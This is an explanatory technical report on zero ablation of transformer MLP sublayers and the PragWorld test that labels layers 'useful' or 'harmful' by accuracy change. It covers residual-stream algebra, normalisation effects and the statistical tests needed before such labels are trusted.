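# Zeroing out transformer MLP sublayers to test whether a layer helps or harms accuracy

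## What happens when the output of an MLP sublayer is set to zero?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, is a stack of layers with the same design. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

In zero ablation of an MLP sublayer, the experimenter runs a trained model as usual but replaces the output of one MLP with a vector of zeros. Ablation in general means replacing a component's output during a run to see what changes. Zeros are the simplest replacement, and common alternatives are the component's average output or its output on a different input. In the test this report covers, the experimenter labels the layer "useful" if accuracy on some task then falls and "harmful" if it rises.

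Researchers ablate a component, or replace its output, to test whether the model's answer depends on it, because observing the component shows only what correlates with the answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual aim as measuring a component's importance by comparing the model's performance with and without it.

### One layer, step by step

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, with hundreds of coordinates in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each sublayer then adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one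 sublayer adds stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it.

Write h_(ℓ−1) for the stream that enters layer ℓ, a_ℓ for the attention output and m_ℓ for the MLP output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the standard layer in steps that amount to this:

a_ℓ = Attention(Norm(h_(ℓ−1)))

m_ℓ = MLP(Norm(h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ))

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

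Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length. In this arrangement, called pre-norm, it rescales the copy of the stream that goes into the sublayer and leaves the stream itself unscaled. Some rescaling is necessary because each sublayer adds another vector to the stream, and the stream's length tends to rise with depth, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports.

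For each token, attention computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. No other part of the layer moves information between tokens.

The MLP then takes the normalised sum of the old stream and the attention output. It expands this vector, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original width. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula for the Llama models, whose design has strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral:

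MLP(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

The matrices W_gate and W_up each expand x to about three or four times its width. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication, so the first expanded vector acts as a gate on the second. W_down brings the product back to the width of the stream. Older models have no gate and use a single expansion followed by a nonlinear function.

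After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a logit, which is its score as the next token before the model turns scores into probabilities. When a question has two candidate answers, the model's preference depends on the margin, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct continuation is "Mary", and on sentences of this kind the small model GPT-2 has a margin of 2.57 for the correct name over the competing one. A negative margin would mean that the model preferred the wrong name.

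### The stream without the MLP's contribution

Setting m_ℓ to zero leaves

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ

Setting an MLP sublayer's output to zero removes one of the many terms that are summed in the residual stream. The stream that entered the layer and the layer's attention output are still there. In a network without a residual stream, a zeroed layer would pass on nothing.

The term m_ℓ is easily confused with the sum h_ℓ. In *PragWorld* (2025), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short conversations, the test zeroes the output of the feed-forward submodule, m_ℓ. A later appendix describes that output as the residual vector just after the submodule, which would be h_ℓ. Zeroing h_ℓ would erase everything the model had computed at that position.

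The *PragWorld* test zeroes the MLP at every token position, one layer at a time. Earlier work by Geva and colleagues on factual recall zeroed MLPs at a single position, the subject of the sentence, but across ten consecutive layers. Although both are zero ablations, there is no reason to expect their numbers to agree.

Within layer ℓ, the attention output does not change, because attention runs before the MLP. (If the model generates several tokens, this holds only for the first, because a different first token changes the text that later tokens are computed from.) From layer ℓ+1 onwards, every sublayer receives a stream that lacks m_ℓ, so its output may change, and so may the input to the next layer.

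Csordás and his co-authors measured how far such changes spread, though they skipped whole layers rather than just MLPs. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems, skipped one layer, and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed relative to its original size. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later contributions much more than skipping one in the second half. However, the late layers mattered about as much as the earlier ones for the final prediction. So a large effect on the answer does not necessarily mean that many later computations depended on the skipped layer.

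### Normalisation rescales what remains

Removing the MLP's output also changes the scale of everything else in the stream, because normalization rescales the stream before the next sublayer receives it. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 4). The sum, (3, 4), has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 makes the first coordinate 0.6. Without the MLP, the stream stays (3, 0), and the scaled first coordinate is 1.0. The next sublayer therefore receives a first coordinate that is two-thirds larger, even though the MLP added nothing to it.

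RMSNorm, the common method in recent models, does essentially this calculation and then multiplies by the square root of the number of coordinates. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate first. Both usually include learned scale factors, which do not affect the point.

In real models the disproportion can be far greater than 3 to 4. Sun and colleagues studied "massive activations", which are values orders of magnitude larger than ordinary ones that appear in a few coordinates of the stream at a small number of tokens. In Llama 2 7B they traced these values to the MLP of the second layer, and found that the MLP of layer 31, the second to last, cancels them. Between those layers, the huge values dominate the stream at those tokens, so normalisation shrinks the remaining coordinates towards zero. Zeroing the second layer's MLP should therefore remove the huge values and also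 greatly magnify everything else that the following layers receive at those tokens.

Rescaling is less of a concern at the end of the model. Dividing the final residual stream by a different length multiplies all logits by the same positive number (exactly so with RMSNorm, which has no bias term), so the leading answer stays the same, although the probabilities and the size of its lead change. Rescaling earlier in the model can change the leading answer, because attention and MLPs respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

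To measure how much of an effect comes from rescaling, an experimenter can freeze the normalisation and repeat the ablation. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small after removing attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. They were looking for backup heads, which take over when others fail. The signal from these heads became sharper with normalisation frozen, so rescaling had not produced it. The ordinary accuracy test lets normalisation adjust, so its result includes the effects of both the missing vector and the rescaling.

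### Direct and total effects

An MLP can influence the answer by adding something to the residual stream that goes straight to the logits, or by changing what later layers compute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separate the two using definitions from causal inference. The total effect of zeroing an MLP is the output after zeroing, with everything downstream recomputed, minus the original output. The direct effect is the same difference when every other component is held at its value from the original run.

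Because the stream is a sum, the direct effect has a simple formula. Let w_A and w_B be the vectors in the output matrix that belong to answers A and B, let L be the number of layers, and let σ be the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Then

margin = (w_A − w_B) · (h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_L + m_L) / σ

and the direct effect of zeroing m_ℓ on the margin is

−(w_A − w_B) · m_ℓ / σ

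This is exact only if σ keeps its value from the intact model, which is why McGrath and colleagues hold it fixed. Suppose the margin in the two-coordinate example depends only on the first coordinate. If the length is fixed at 5, removing (0, 4) has no direct effect, because the first coordinate stays at 0.6. If the model recalculates the length, the same removal raises the margin by 0.4.

The direct and total effects of zeroing an MLP can differ greatly. If the MLP contributes 1.5 to the margin directly, and later layers contribute 1.0 more when it is zeroed, the direct effect is −1.5 but the total effect is only −0.5. This partial restoration of the output by later components is called self-repair. Later layers can also lower the margin further, which makes the total effect larger in magnitude than the direct effect.

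The effect of zeroing an MLP output also depends on the token position. The model computes its next-token logits from the residual stream at the last position, so only the MLP output there affects them directly. An MLP output at an earlier token can affect them only if attention in a later layer carries its information to the last position. No attention follows the final layer's MLP, so zeroing that MLP at earlier tokens doesn't change the next-token prediction.

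Accuracy after zero ablation always reflects the total effect, because the experimenter does not hold later layers fixed and accuracy depends only on whether the final margin has the correct sign.

### Interventions that resemble it

Many published results relevant to MLPs come from removing whole layers, which removes the attention output along with the MLP output, so h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1). Csordás and his co-authors do this by passing the incoming stream directly to the next layer, and *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) uses the same procedure. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) instead set all attention and MLP weights and biases in the layer to zero. They write the result as LayerNorm(h_(ℓ−1)), but the models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are pre-norm, so the stream should pass through the layer unchanged.

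The effect of removing a whole layer does not limit how much removing its MLP alone can raise or lower accuracy. If attention in a layer helps and the MLP hurts, removing both may leave accuracy about the same, while removing only the MLP raises it. Removing only the MLP can also lower accuracy more than removing both when the MLP processes what attention has just added to the residual stream. Zeroing the MLP then leaves the attention output in a raw form that later layers rarely receive.

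Zeroing an MLP's weights can also make its output zero, but any biases, which are constant vectors added regardless of input, may have to be zeroed too. In a classic MLP of the form W_2 · φ(W_1 · x + b_1) + b_2, where φ is the nonlinear function, setting W_2 to zero leaves b_2, which the sublayer still adds at every token. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) therefore sets both W_2 and b_2 to zero in a training recipe that starts with an MLP whose output is zero. Many recent models avoid this problem. Llama, PaLM and OLMo, for example, have no such biases (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). With the gated formula above, zeroing any one of the three matrices is enough.

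Zeroing a single neuron is a much smaller intervention. Ferrando and colleagues write the MLP output as a sum over neurons,

m_ℓ = n_1 · v_1 + n_2 · v_2 + …

where n_u is the activation of neuron u and v_u is the fixed vector that this neuron adds to the stream. Setting n_u to zero deletes one term. A model whose stream has 4,000 coordinates has perhaps 12,000 to 16,000 such terms in each MLP, and zero ablation of the sublayer deletes all of them together.

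### Models with a different layer

Some models run attention and the MLP in parallel. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the layer as x + Attn(LN_1(x)) + FF(LN_2(x)), where FF is the MLP and LN is LayerNorm, and *Command A* (2025) also describes a parallel block. Zeroing the MLP still leaves the incoming stream plus the attention output. But a parallel MLP takes the layer's original input, as *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) explains, so unlike in a sequential layer, the removed output cannot include any response to attention in the same layer.

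Other models put normalisation after the MLP. The formula in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) is h + RMSNorm(MLP(h)), and Gemma 2 normalises on both sides of the MLP, which *Peri-LN* (2025) analyses. RMSNorm has no bias, so in practice it maps a zero vector to zero. A LayerNorm there would output its bias vector, so the experimenter would have to zero the output after normalisation.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) contrasts OLMo 2 with the original 2017 transformer, which normalised the whole sum, Norm(x + f(x)). In the original design, the residual stream is still normalised when f(x) is zero, so it does not pass through unchanged. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess-playing network of this older type. To disable the later layers, it zeroes their attention and MLP outputs and keeps the normalisation and its scale factors, but also sets the normalisation biases to zero.

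In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP sublayer is a collection of smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. "Zeroing the MLP" could mean removing one expert, the selected experts or the entire sublayer, and the difference is large. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), removing the five most heavily weighted active experts from one layer of OLMoE, a model with about 7 billion parameters, raised the average loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, in units called nats) by 0.02 to 0.08 nats in five of the six layers tested, and by 0.35 nats in layer 15. In a much smaller model in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), an ablation that zeroed the experts raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 33.9 to 494.5, an increase in loss of about 2.7 nats. Because the models differ, these results are only roughly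 comparable.

Some of these models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of what the router selects. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that shared experts dominate the sublayer's output. Zeroing only the routed experts therefore leaves most of that output in place.

The simple sum does not hold in models with hyper-connections. These models replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, typically up to four, and use learned weights to control how sublayers read from and add to the streams. Several recent language models already use a simplified form of hyper-connections, according to *GHC* (2026). An experimenter can still zero an MLP's output in a model with hyper-connections, but doing so removes a vector that would have been added to several streams in different amounts. Most interpretability methods assume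 a single stream and do not carry over naturally, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026).

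## How does the test label a layer useful or harmful?

To get a label from zero ablation, the experimenter repeats it for every layer on the same set of questions:

1. Choose a task with known answers, a prompt, and a rule for reading off the model's answer.
2. Run the intact model on every item and record its accuracy, A_0.
3. Zero the MLP output at layer ℓ, run the same items again and record the accuracy, A_ℓ.
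4. Restore that MLP and go back to step 3 with the next layer, until no layers are left.
5. Compare each A_ℓ with A_0.

The formulas in *PragWorld* are for yes-or-no questions. If x_i is a conversation, q_i a question about it and y_i the correct answer, the model with a zeroed MLP gives whichever answer has the higher probability:

ŷ_i = argmax_(y ∈ {yes, no}) P_(MLP_ℓ → 0)(y | x_i + q_i)

Its accuracy on a dataset D with |D| items is

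A_ℓ = (1/|D|) · Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = y_i]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A_0 is the same average without the zeroing. The layer is useful if A_ℓ < A_0 and harmful if A_ℓ > A_0. An exact tie gives no label.

The test labels a layer only by whether accuracy falls or rises when the layer is zeroed, not by how much. If the intact model gets 375 of 500 questions right, a layer is useful when zeroing it leaves 374 right and harmful when it leaves 376, even if a one-question difference is just noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to this kind of intervention, advises care with discrete measures and recommends adding a continuous one, such as the margin.

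*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses graded labels instead. It tests each layer of the 30-layer model SmolLM2-135M by replacing all of the layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. The layer is "redundant" if perplexity rises by less than 10%, "minor" from 10%, "important" from 30% and "critical" from 100%. If perplexity falls, the layer is an "anti-layer", which corresponds to "harmful" here.

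The test restores each MLP before zeroing the next, so every label describes a layer with all the others in place. Researchers who compress models often skip this step. The method in *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models* (2025) also removes each layer in turn (the whole layer, not just its MLP) and records the drop in quality. But it then permanently deletes the least important layer and measures the rest again in the shortened model, where their importance may have changed.

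The test needs no training. A model with L layers takes L + 1 evaluations, one with the model intact and one with each MLP zeroed, so 32 layers and 500 questions require 33 × 500 = 16,500 runs. Nothing before the zeroed MLP changes, so an experimenter can save the residual stream from the intact run and start each ablated run at that point. This roughly halves the total number of layers computed.

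### Choices that can change the label

A layer's label depends heavily on the answer format. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed whole layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When they scored the models by the probability given to each possible answer, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

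If the model generates more than one token, the experimenter must also decide whether to keep the MLP zeroed throughout generation or only while the model processes the prompt. If it stays zeroed throughout, small errors can build up, because the damaged model produces each token and then takes it as input for the next. *PragWorld* largely avoids this issue because its prompts instruct the model to answer "yes" or "no" first.

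Token positions matter too, as does the number of MLPs zeroed at once. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, tested both in Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that takes images as well as text. The task was to locate liver lesions in CT scans, and image tokens make up most of such a prompt. Lee measured the loss on 80 correct answers, not accuracy. The intact model had a loss of 0.653, and zeroing MLPs in the middle of the model changed it as follows:

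| MLPs zeroed | Token positions | Change in loss | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 19–21 | Image | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21 | Text | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21 | All | +0.696 | 80 of 80 |
| Layer 19 | Image | +0.003 | 43 of 80 |
| Layer 20 | Image | −0.058 | 22 of 80 |
| Layer 21 | Image | −0.002 | 38 of 80 |

The same three MLPs were about fifteen times as important at text tokens as at image tokens. At image tokens, the changes in loss from zeroing each MLP separately add up to −0.057, but zeroing all three together raised the loss by 0.044. If we apply the sign rule to loss, layer 20 is harmful on its own but belongs to a useful group.

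Other experiments also find that joint effects differ from the sum of single ones. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the prompt and then restored MLP outputs from an uncorrupted run, rather than removing them. In GPT-2 XL, restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLPs together had a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. They recommend starting with single layers, restoring neighbouring layers together only if the single effects are small, and treating the result as a joint effect of all the restored layers.

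### The test on *PragWorld*'s conversations

*PragWorld* is the main published case of the test as defined here. Its researchers took short conversations about, for example, who left which fruit in which room, and made small changes to the wording. There are seven types of change:

- negating a statement
- swapping two people, objects or places
- substituting one of these for another
- changing a number
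- changing "all" to "some" or the reverse
- changing "and" to "or" or the reverse
- adding a detail that conflicts with common sense.

Some changes reverse the correct answer, and others leave it unchanged. A model that follows the conversation should answer correctly in both cases.

The manual split of the dataset has 500 items, which the researchers wrote and checked by hand. The synthetic split has 2,114 items, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the conversations, simple algorithms altered them, and the researchers annotated the answers. The benchmark's main measure is robust accuracy, which counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers the original and every altered version correctly. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, answers 75% of the individual items in the manual split correctly, but its robust accuracy there is 49%. The layer test uses accuracy on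 individual items. Zeroing an MLP could therefore raise the test score while lowering robust accuracy. This would happen if it corrected several answers in conversations that still contained another mistake, but added one mistake to a conversation that had none.

*PragWorld* also doesn't make clear which split the labels come from. It defines A_ℓ over "the entire dataset", which could mean either split or both. This could matter because Phi-3.5-mini answers "no" too often on the manual split, where it gets 66% of "yes" items and 86% of "no" items right, and "yes" too often on the synthetic split, where it gets 91% and 70% right. An MLP that only pushed the model towards "yes" might look useful on the manual split and harmful on the synthetic one.

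The researchers zero "all aligned token positions", which presumably means every position. Alignment matters for a companion method that copies vectors between an original conversation and its altered version, but zeroing needs only one conversation.

In Phi-3.5-mini, zeroing layers 2, 9 and 16 lowered accuracy, and zeroing layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 raised it. (Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 31 is the last.) That makes three useful layers and seven harmful ones, and leaves 22 without a label. Under the formal rule, a layer goes without a label only if A_ℓ equals A_0 exactly. Either there were many exact ties or the researchers disregarded small changes, but they state no threshold and show the sizes of the changes only in a graph. They suggest that accuracy rose because the harmful layers contain spurious signals or shortcuts, but the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

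The influence of harmful layers also varied with the type of wording change. It was greatest when "and" had been replaced with "or" or the reverse, and smallest when two entities had been swapped.

The companion method runs the model on the original conversation but replaces the whole residual stream at one layer with the stream from the altered conversation. *PragWorld* calls the resulting change in the answer's probability a "direct effect", but later layers react to the replacement, so it is a total effect in the terms used above. In one example, using a version of Phi-3.5-mini fine-tuned on the task, the effect was small for replacements up to layer 16 and then changed sharply between layers 16 and 17. We can't tell from this change whether the MLP at layer 17 helps or harms, because the stream at layer 17 includes the output of every earlier sublayer.

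### How this differs from the earlier test on factual recall

*PragWorld* takes its zeroing method from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which used it for a different purpose, to find which sublayers supply facts about a subject. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for instance, the subject is Beats Music and the model should continue with "Apple". Geva and colleagues zeroed ten consecutive MLPs at the subject's last token, converted the subject's vector at a later layer into scores for vocabulary tokens, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. In a 48-layer GPT-2 model, zeroing early MLPs reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on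 average, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

This is good evidence that the early MLPs, as a group, add information about the subject. It does not show whether any single one is useful, because the experimenters always removed ten together (fewer near the end of the model). They also used only prompts that the model already completed correctly, so A_0 was 100%, no ablation could raise accuracy, and no layer could count as harmful. *PragWorld* includes the items that the model gets wrong, so its test can label a layer harmful.

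### Two training methods built on the labels

The *PragWorld* researchers went on to use the labels in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular task. They add two terms to the usual loss:

Loss = L_CE + α · L_amplify + β · L_suppress

L_CE is the usual next-token cross-entropy loss. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers set whichever one they were using to 0.001.

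Useful Layer Amplification attaches a small two-layer classifier f_ℓ to the MLP output of each useful layer and trains it to predict the correct answer. If U is the set of useful layers and v_(ℓ,i) is the output at layer ℓ for item i, the added loss is

L_amplify = (1/|U|) · Σ_(ℓ∈U) (1/|D|) · Σ_i CE(f_ℓ(v_(ℓ,i)), y_i)

where CE is again cross-entropy. Training changes the model as well as the classifiers, so it encourages each of these MLPs to produce an output from which the answer is easy to read. Later layers need not make any use of that, though. The added loss can fall even if the model's own answers stay the same.

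Harmful Layer Suppression penalises large outputs. With H as the set of harmful layers,

L_suppress = (1/|H|) · Σ_(ℓ∈H) (1/|D|) · Σ_i ‖v_(ℓ,i)‖²

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates of v (an L2 penalty).

Because *PragWorld* describes the MLP's output in the two ways mentioned earlier, it is unclear which vector the penalty applies to. If v is the MLP output m_ℓ, the penalty suppresses the layer in the ordinary sense, pushing its output towards zero as a gradual version of the ablation. If v is the stream h_ℓ, the penalty would not suppress the layer in that sense and could even favour a larger MLP output. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) before the MLP adds its output. An MLP output of zero leaves a penalty of 9, while an output of (−2, 0) reduces it to 1 by cancelling most of the stream.

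The researchers also chose layers differently from the formulas, which define U and H as all the useful and all the harmful layers. In Phi-3.5-mini, they amplified layers 2 and 9 but not 16, and suppressed layers 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 but not 5 and 6. They do not explain the omissions. In Qwen2.5 7B, they amplified layers 0, 3 and 13 and, in a separate run, suppressed layers 5, 15, 19 and 20.

After training, they repeated the layer test. They report that zeroing any single MLP gave lower accuracy than the intact, newly trained model, for amplification in both models and for suppression in Qwen2.5 7B. (For suppression in Phi-3.5-mini, they show a curve but don't state this in words.) By the test's rule, every layer had become useful, including those that were harmful before.

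### Was the harm suppressed, or did the layers become necessary?

The researchers conclude that their methods reduced the effect of the harmful layers. Those layers' MLP outputs still mattered after training, though, because zeroing them lowered accuracy. If training had shrunk an output to almost nothing, A_ℓ would be about equal to A_0. A weaker version of the conclusion is still possible, in which training removed a harmful part of each output and left a helpful part.

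But a simpler explanation is that fine-tuning may make a model depend more on all its layers, however the test had labeled them. Training adjusts the layers to work together and does not optimize the model to work without one of them. If a slightly smaller output from some MLP would reduce the loss, training will tend to shrink that output, so the easy gains from removing the MLP should disappear. A more accurate model also has fewer mistakes left for an ablation to correct.

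An experiment with a different architecture supports this explanation. The language model in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) has MLPs in which some units compute approximate versions of logical operations. Late in training, zeroing these units in all layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats. As a control, zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the loss by 1.11 nats early in training and by 4.63 nats at the end. The paper attributes most of that growth to the parts of the network generally adapting to one another. The evidence for *PragWorld* is indirect, because the experiment covered a model's main training rather than a short fine-tuning run. Still, it shows that the damage from an ablation can increase steeply even when training doesn't single out the ablated units.

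*PragWorld* also found that zeroing the harmful layers in Qwen2.5 7B lowered accuracy after Useful Layer Amplification, which does not penalize those layers. Suppression was therefore not necessary for the change. The amplified layers might have altered the role of the harmful ones, but fine-tuning alone would explain the result just as well.

The natural control is a model fine-tuned on the same data with α and β set to zero. *PragWorld* includes an ordinary fine-tuned version of Phi-3.5-mini, but reports its layer-by-layer results for only two of the seven types of wording change, the "and"/"or" changes and the swaps. On both, harmful layers had less influence than in the original model, and zeroing the final layers now lowered accuracy. So ordinary fine-tuning produced at least part of the change that the researchers credit to their special losses, but we cannot tell how much without results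 for the whole dataset.

Different prompts are another problem with comparing the models before and after training. The researchers asked the original models for a yes or no followed by an explanation, but asked the fine-tuned models for the label alone. If they kept these prompts for the layer test, some of the difference between the models could come from the prompts.

It is also unclear whether the special losses made the models more robust. The *PragWorld* project page states that these losses "significantly improve robustness", but the gains it lists come from ordinary fine-tuning. That raised robust accuracy on the manual split from 49.0% to 52.0% for Phi-3.5-mini and from 37.8% to 55.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. Neither the paper nor the page gives a robust accuracy for amplification or suppression.

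Two more training runs would do much to settle the matter. One would fine-tune the model normally and then test every layer. The other would apply the suppression penalty to the same number of layers, chosen at random. If every layer tested as useful in both runs, the original labels would have contributed nothing to that result. Measuring the size of each penalised MLP's output before and after training would also help, since whether a layer has been suppressed depends partly on that size.

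## When is a change in accuracy enough to label a layer?

Suppose zeroing one MLP raises accuracy on 500 questions from 75% to 77%, so the layer counts as harmful under the test's rule. That net gain of ten answers could be due to chance. If zeroing corrected 35 answers and spoiled 25, for example, 60 tosses of a fair coin would often split at least that unevenly.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, makes this comparison. It uses only the answers that changed. With c corrected answers and s spoiled ones,

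z = (c − s) / √(c + s)

Here z is 10/√60 ≈ 1.29, which gives p ≈ 0.20. If zeroing this MLP had no tendency to help or hurt, a net difference of ten or more answers would occur about one time in five, or about one in four by an exact binomial calculation. The standard error of the gain is √60/500, or 1.55 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +5 points. The layer could therefore be harmful, slightly useful or neither.

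The same two-point gain can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2 points | 2.24 | 0.03 |
| 35 | 25 | 2 points | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| 105 | 95 | 2 points | 0.71 | 0.48 |

A reader who sees only A_0 and A_ℓ cannot tell these cases apart. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 2.7 points here, which is too large because both come from the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference in score on each question.

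*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies McNemar's test to compressed models, which raise the same problem as ablated ones. The paper compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions. In one version, 9.0% of answers changed between right and wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002). In another, 8.7% changed, but accuracy did not fall. The paper uses a one-sided test because it is only concerned with detecting losses. Zeroing out a layer can lower or raise accuracy, so testing a layer requires a two-sided test.

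They also ran the unaltered model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of answers changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. This happens because computers add long lists of numbers in varying orders, and the tiny rounding differences build up. On 500 questions, 1.3% is six or seven answers. A difference of one or two correct answers, which is enough for a label under the strict rule, could therefore come from rerunning the intact model. Running the intact model twice takes little compute and shows how large this noise is.

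### Related questions and small samples

McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent, but *PragWorld*'s are not. Several of them are altered versions of the same conversation, and an MLP that causes an error on one version may do so on the others. Miller measured how much such grouping changes the standard error of ordinary accuracy scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error that accounts for grouping was about three times the one that assumes independence. The ratio was 1.9 on a test that translates the same maths questions into several languages, and only 1.1 on another reading test. The remedy is to treat each group, rather than each question, as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), for example, resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

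A sample of 500 questions is also small for detecting an effect of this size. If zeroing an MLP truly raises accuracy by 2 points and changes 12% of answers, as in the example, an experimenter needs about 2,350 independent questions for an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05.

A layer can miss that threshold, and so get no label, either because its MLP hardly matters for the task or because the sample is too small to tell. To show that a layer makes little difference, the experimenter has to choose a range in advance, such as one point either way, and show that the confidence interval lies inside it. The interval from −1 to +5 does not.

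### Testing every layer

The test usually covers all layers, and this makes chance results much more likely. Suppose a model has 32 layers and zeroing any of their MLPs has no real effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is

1 − 0.95^32 ≈ 0.81

On average, 1.6 layers would pass. Their apparent effects would also be misleadingly large. The largest of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.07, so with a standard error of 1.55 points, zeroing the layer with the largest apparent gain would appear to raise accuracy by an average of 2.07 × 1.55 ≈ 3.2 points.

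In practice the layers share the same questions and the same A_0, so their results tend to be positively correlated. The chance of at least one false label is therefore usually below 81%, but false labels can also occur together. If the intact model gets unusually many close calls wrong in this sample, many layers will look harmful at once.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which standard software found signs of social emotion in a dead fish because the analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the mistake in a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of the model's internal values still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive when many combinations of layer and direction were tested. Rankings of whole models have the same weakness. Chandrahas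 (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published comparison of nine models on the MMLU exam and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for the 36 possible pairs.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 32 layers the threshold is 0.05/32 ≈ 0.0016. If 60 answers change, zeroing would have to correct 43 and spoil 17, a gain of 5.2 points, to justify a label. The sample needed to detect a true 2-point effect roughly doubles, to about 4,800 questions. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

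Both methods limit the chance of any false label. An experimenter who wants a list of candidate layers and can accept a few mistakes may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of labels that are false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses it for 18 interventions across six models.

A permutation test can account for correlation between the layers' results. For each question, the experimenter tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the intact and ablated results for all 32 layers together. The experimenter then recomputes z for every layer and records the largest absolute value. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large that maximum tends to be by chance. A layer gets a label only if the absolute value of its original z exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) corrects a 32-layer sweep in this way, although its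 intervention replaces internal vectors with others instead of zeroing them.

### Fresh questions for the chosen layer

Correcting for the number of layers tested guards against false labels, but the estimated effect of the layer that looks most harmful is still too large on average, because luck helped it rank first. The experimenter can remove this bias by picking that layer using half of the questions and measuring its effect on the other half. If the layer has no real effect, its average gain on the second half is zero instead of 3.2 points. Only one layer is tested on the second half, so the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05 applies.

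Splitting the questions into halves of 250 makes the estimates less precise, raising the standard error from 1.55 to about 2.2 points. In a dataset like *PragWorld*, all versions of a conversation also have to go into the same half, or the second half will include variants of conversations already used in the first.

### Random controls

Even a reliable change in accuracy may depend little on what that MLP computes, since any disturbance of similar size at that depth might have caused the same change. A random control tests for this.

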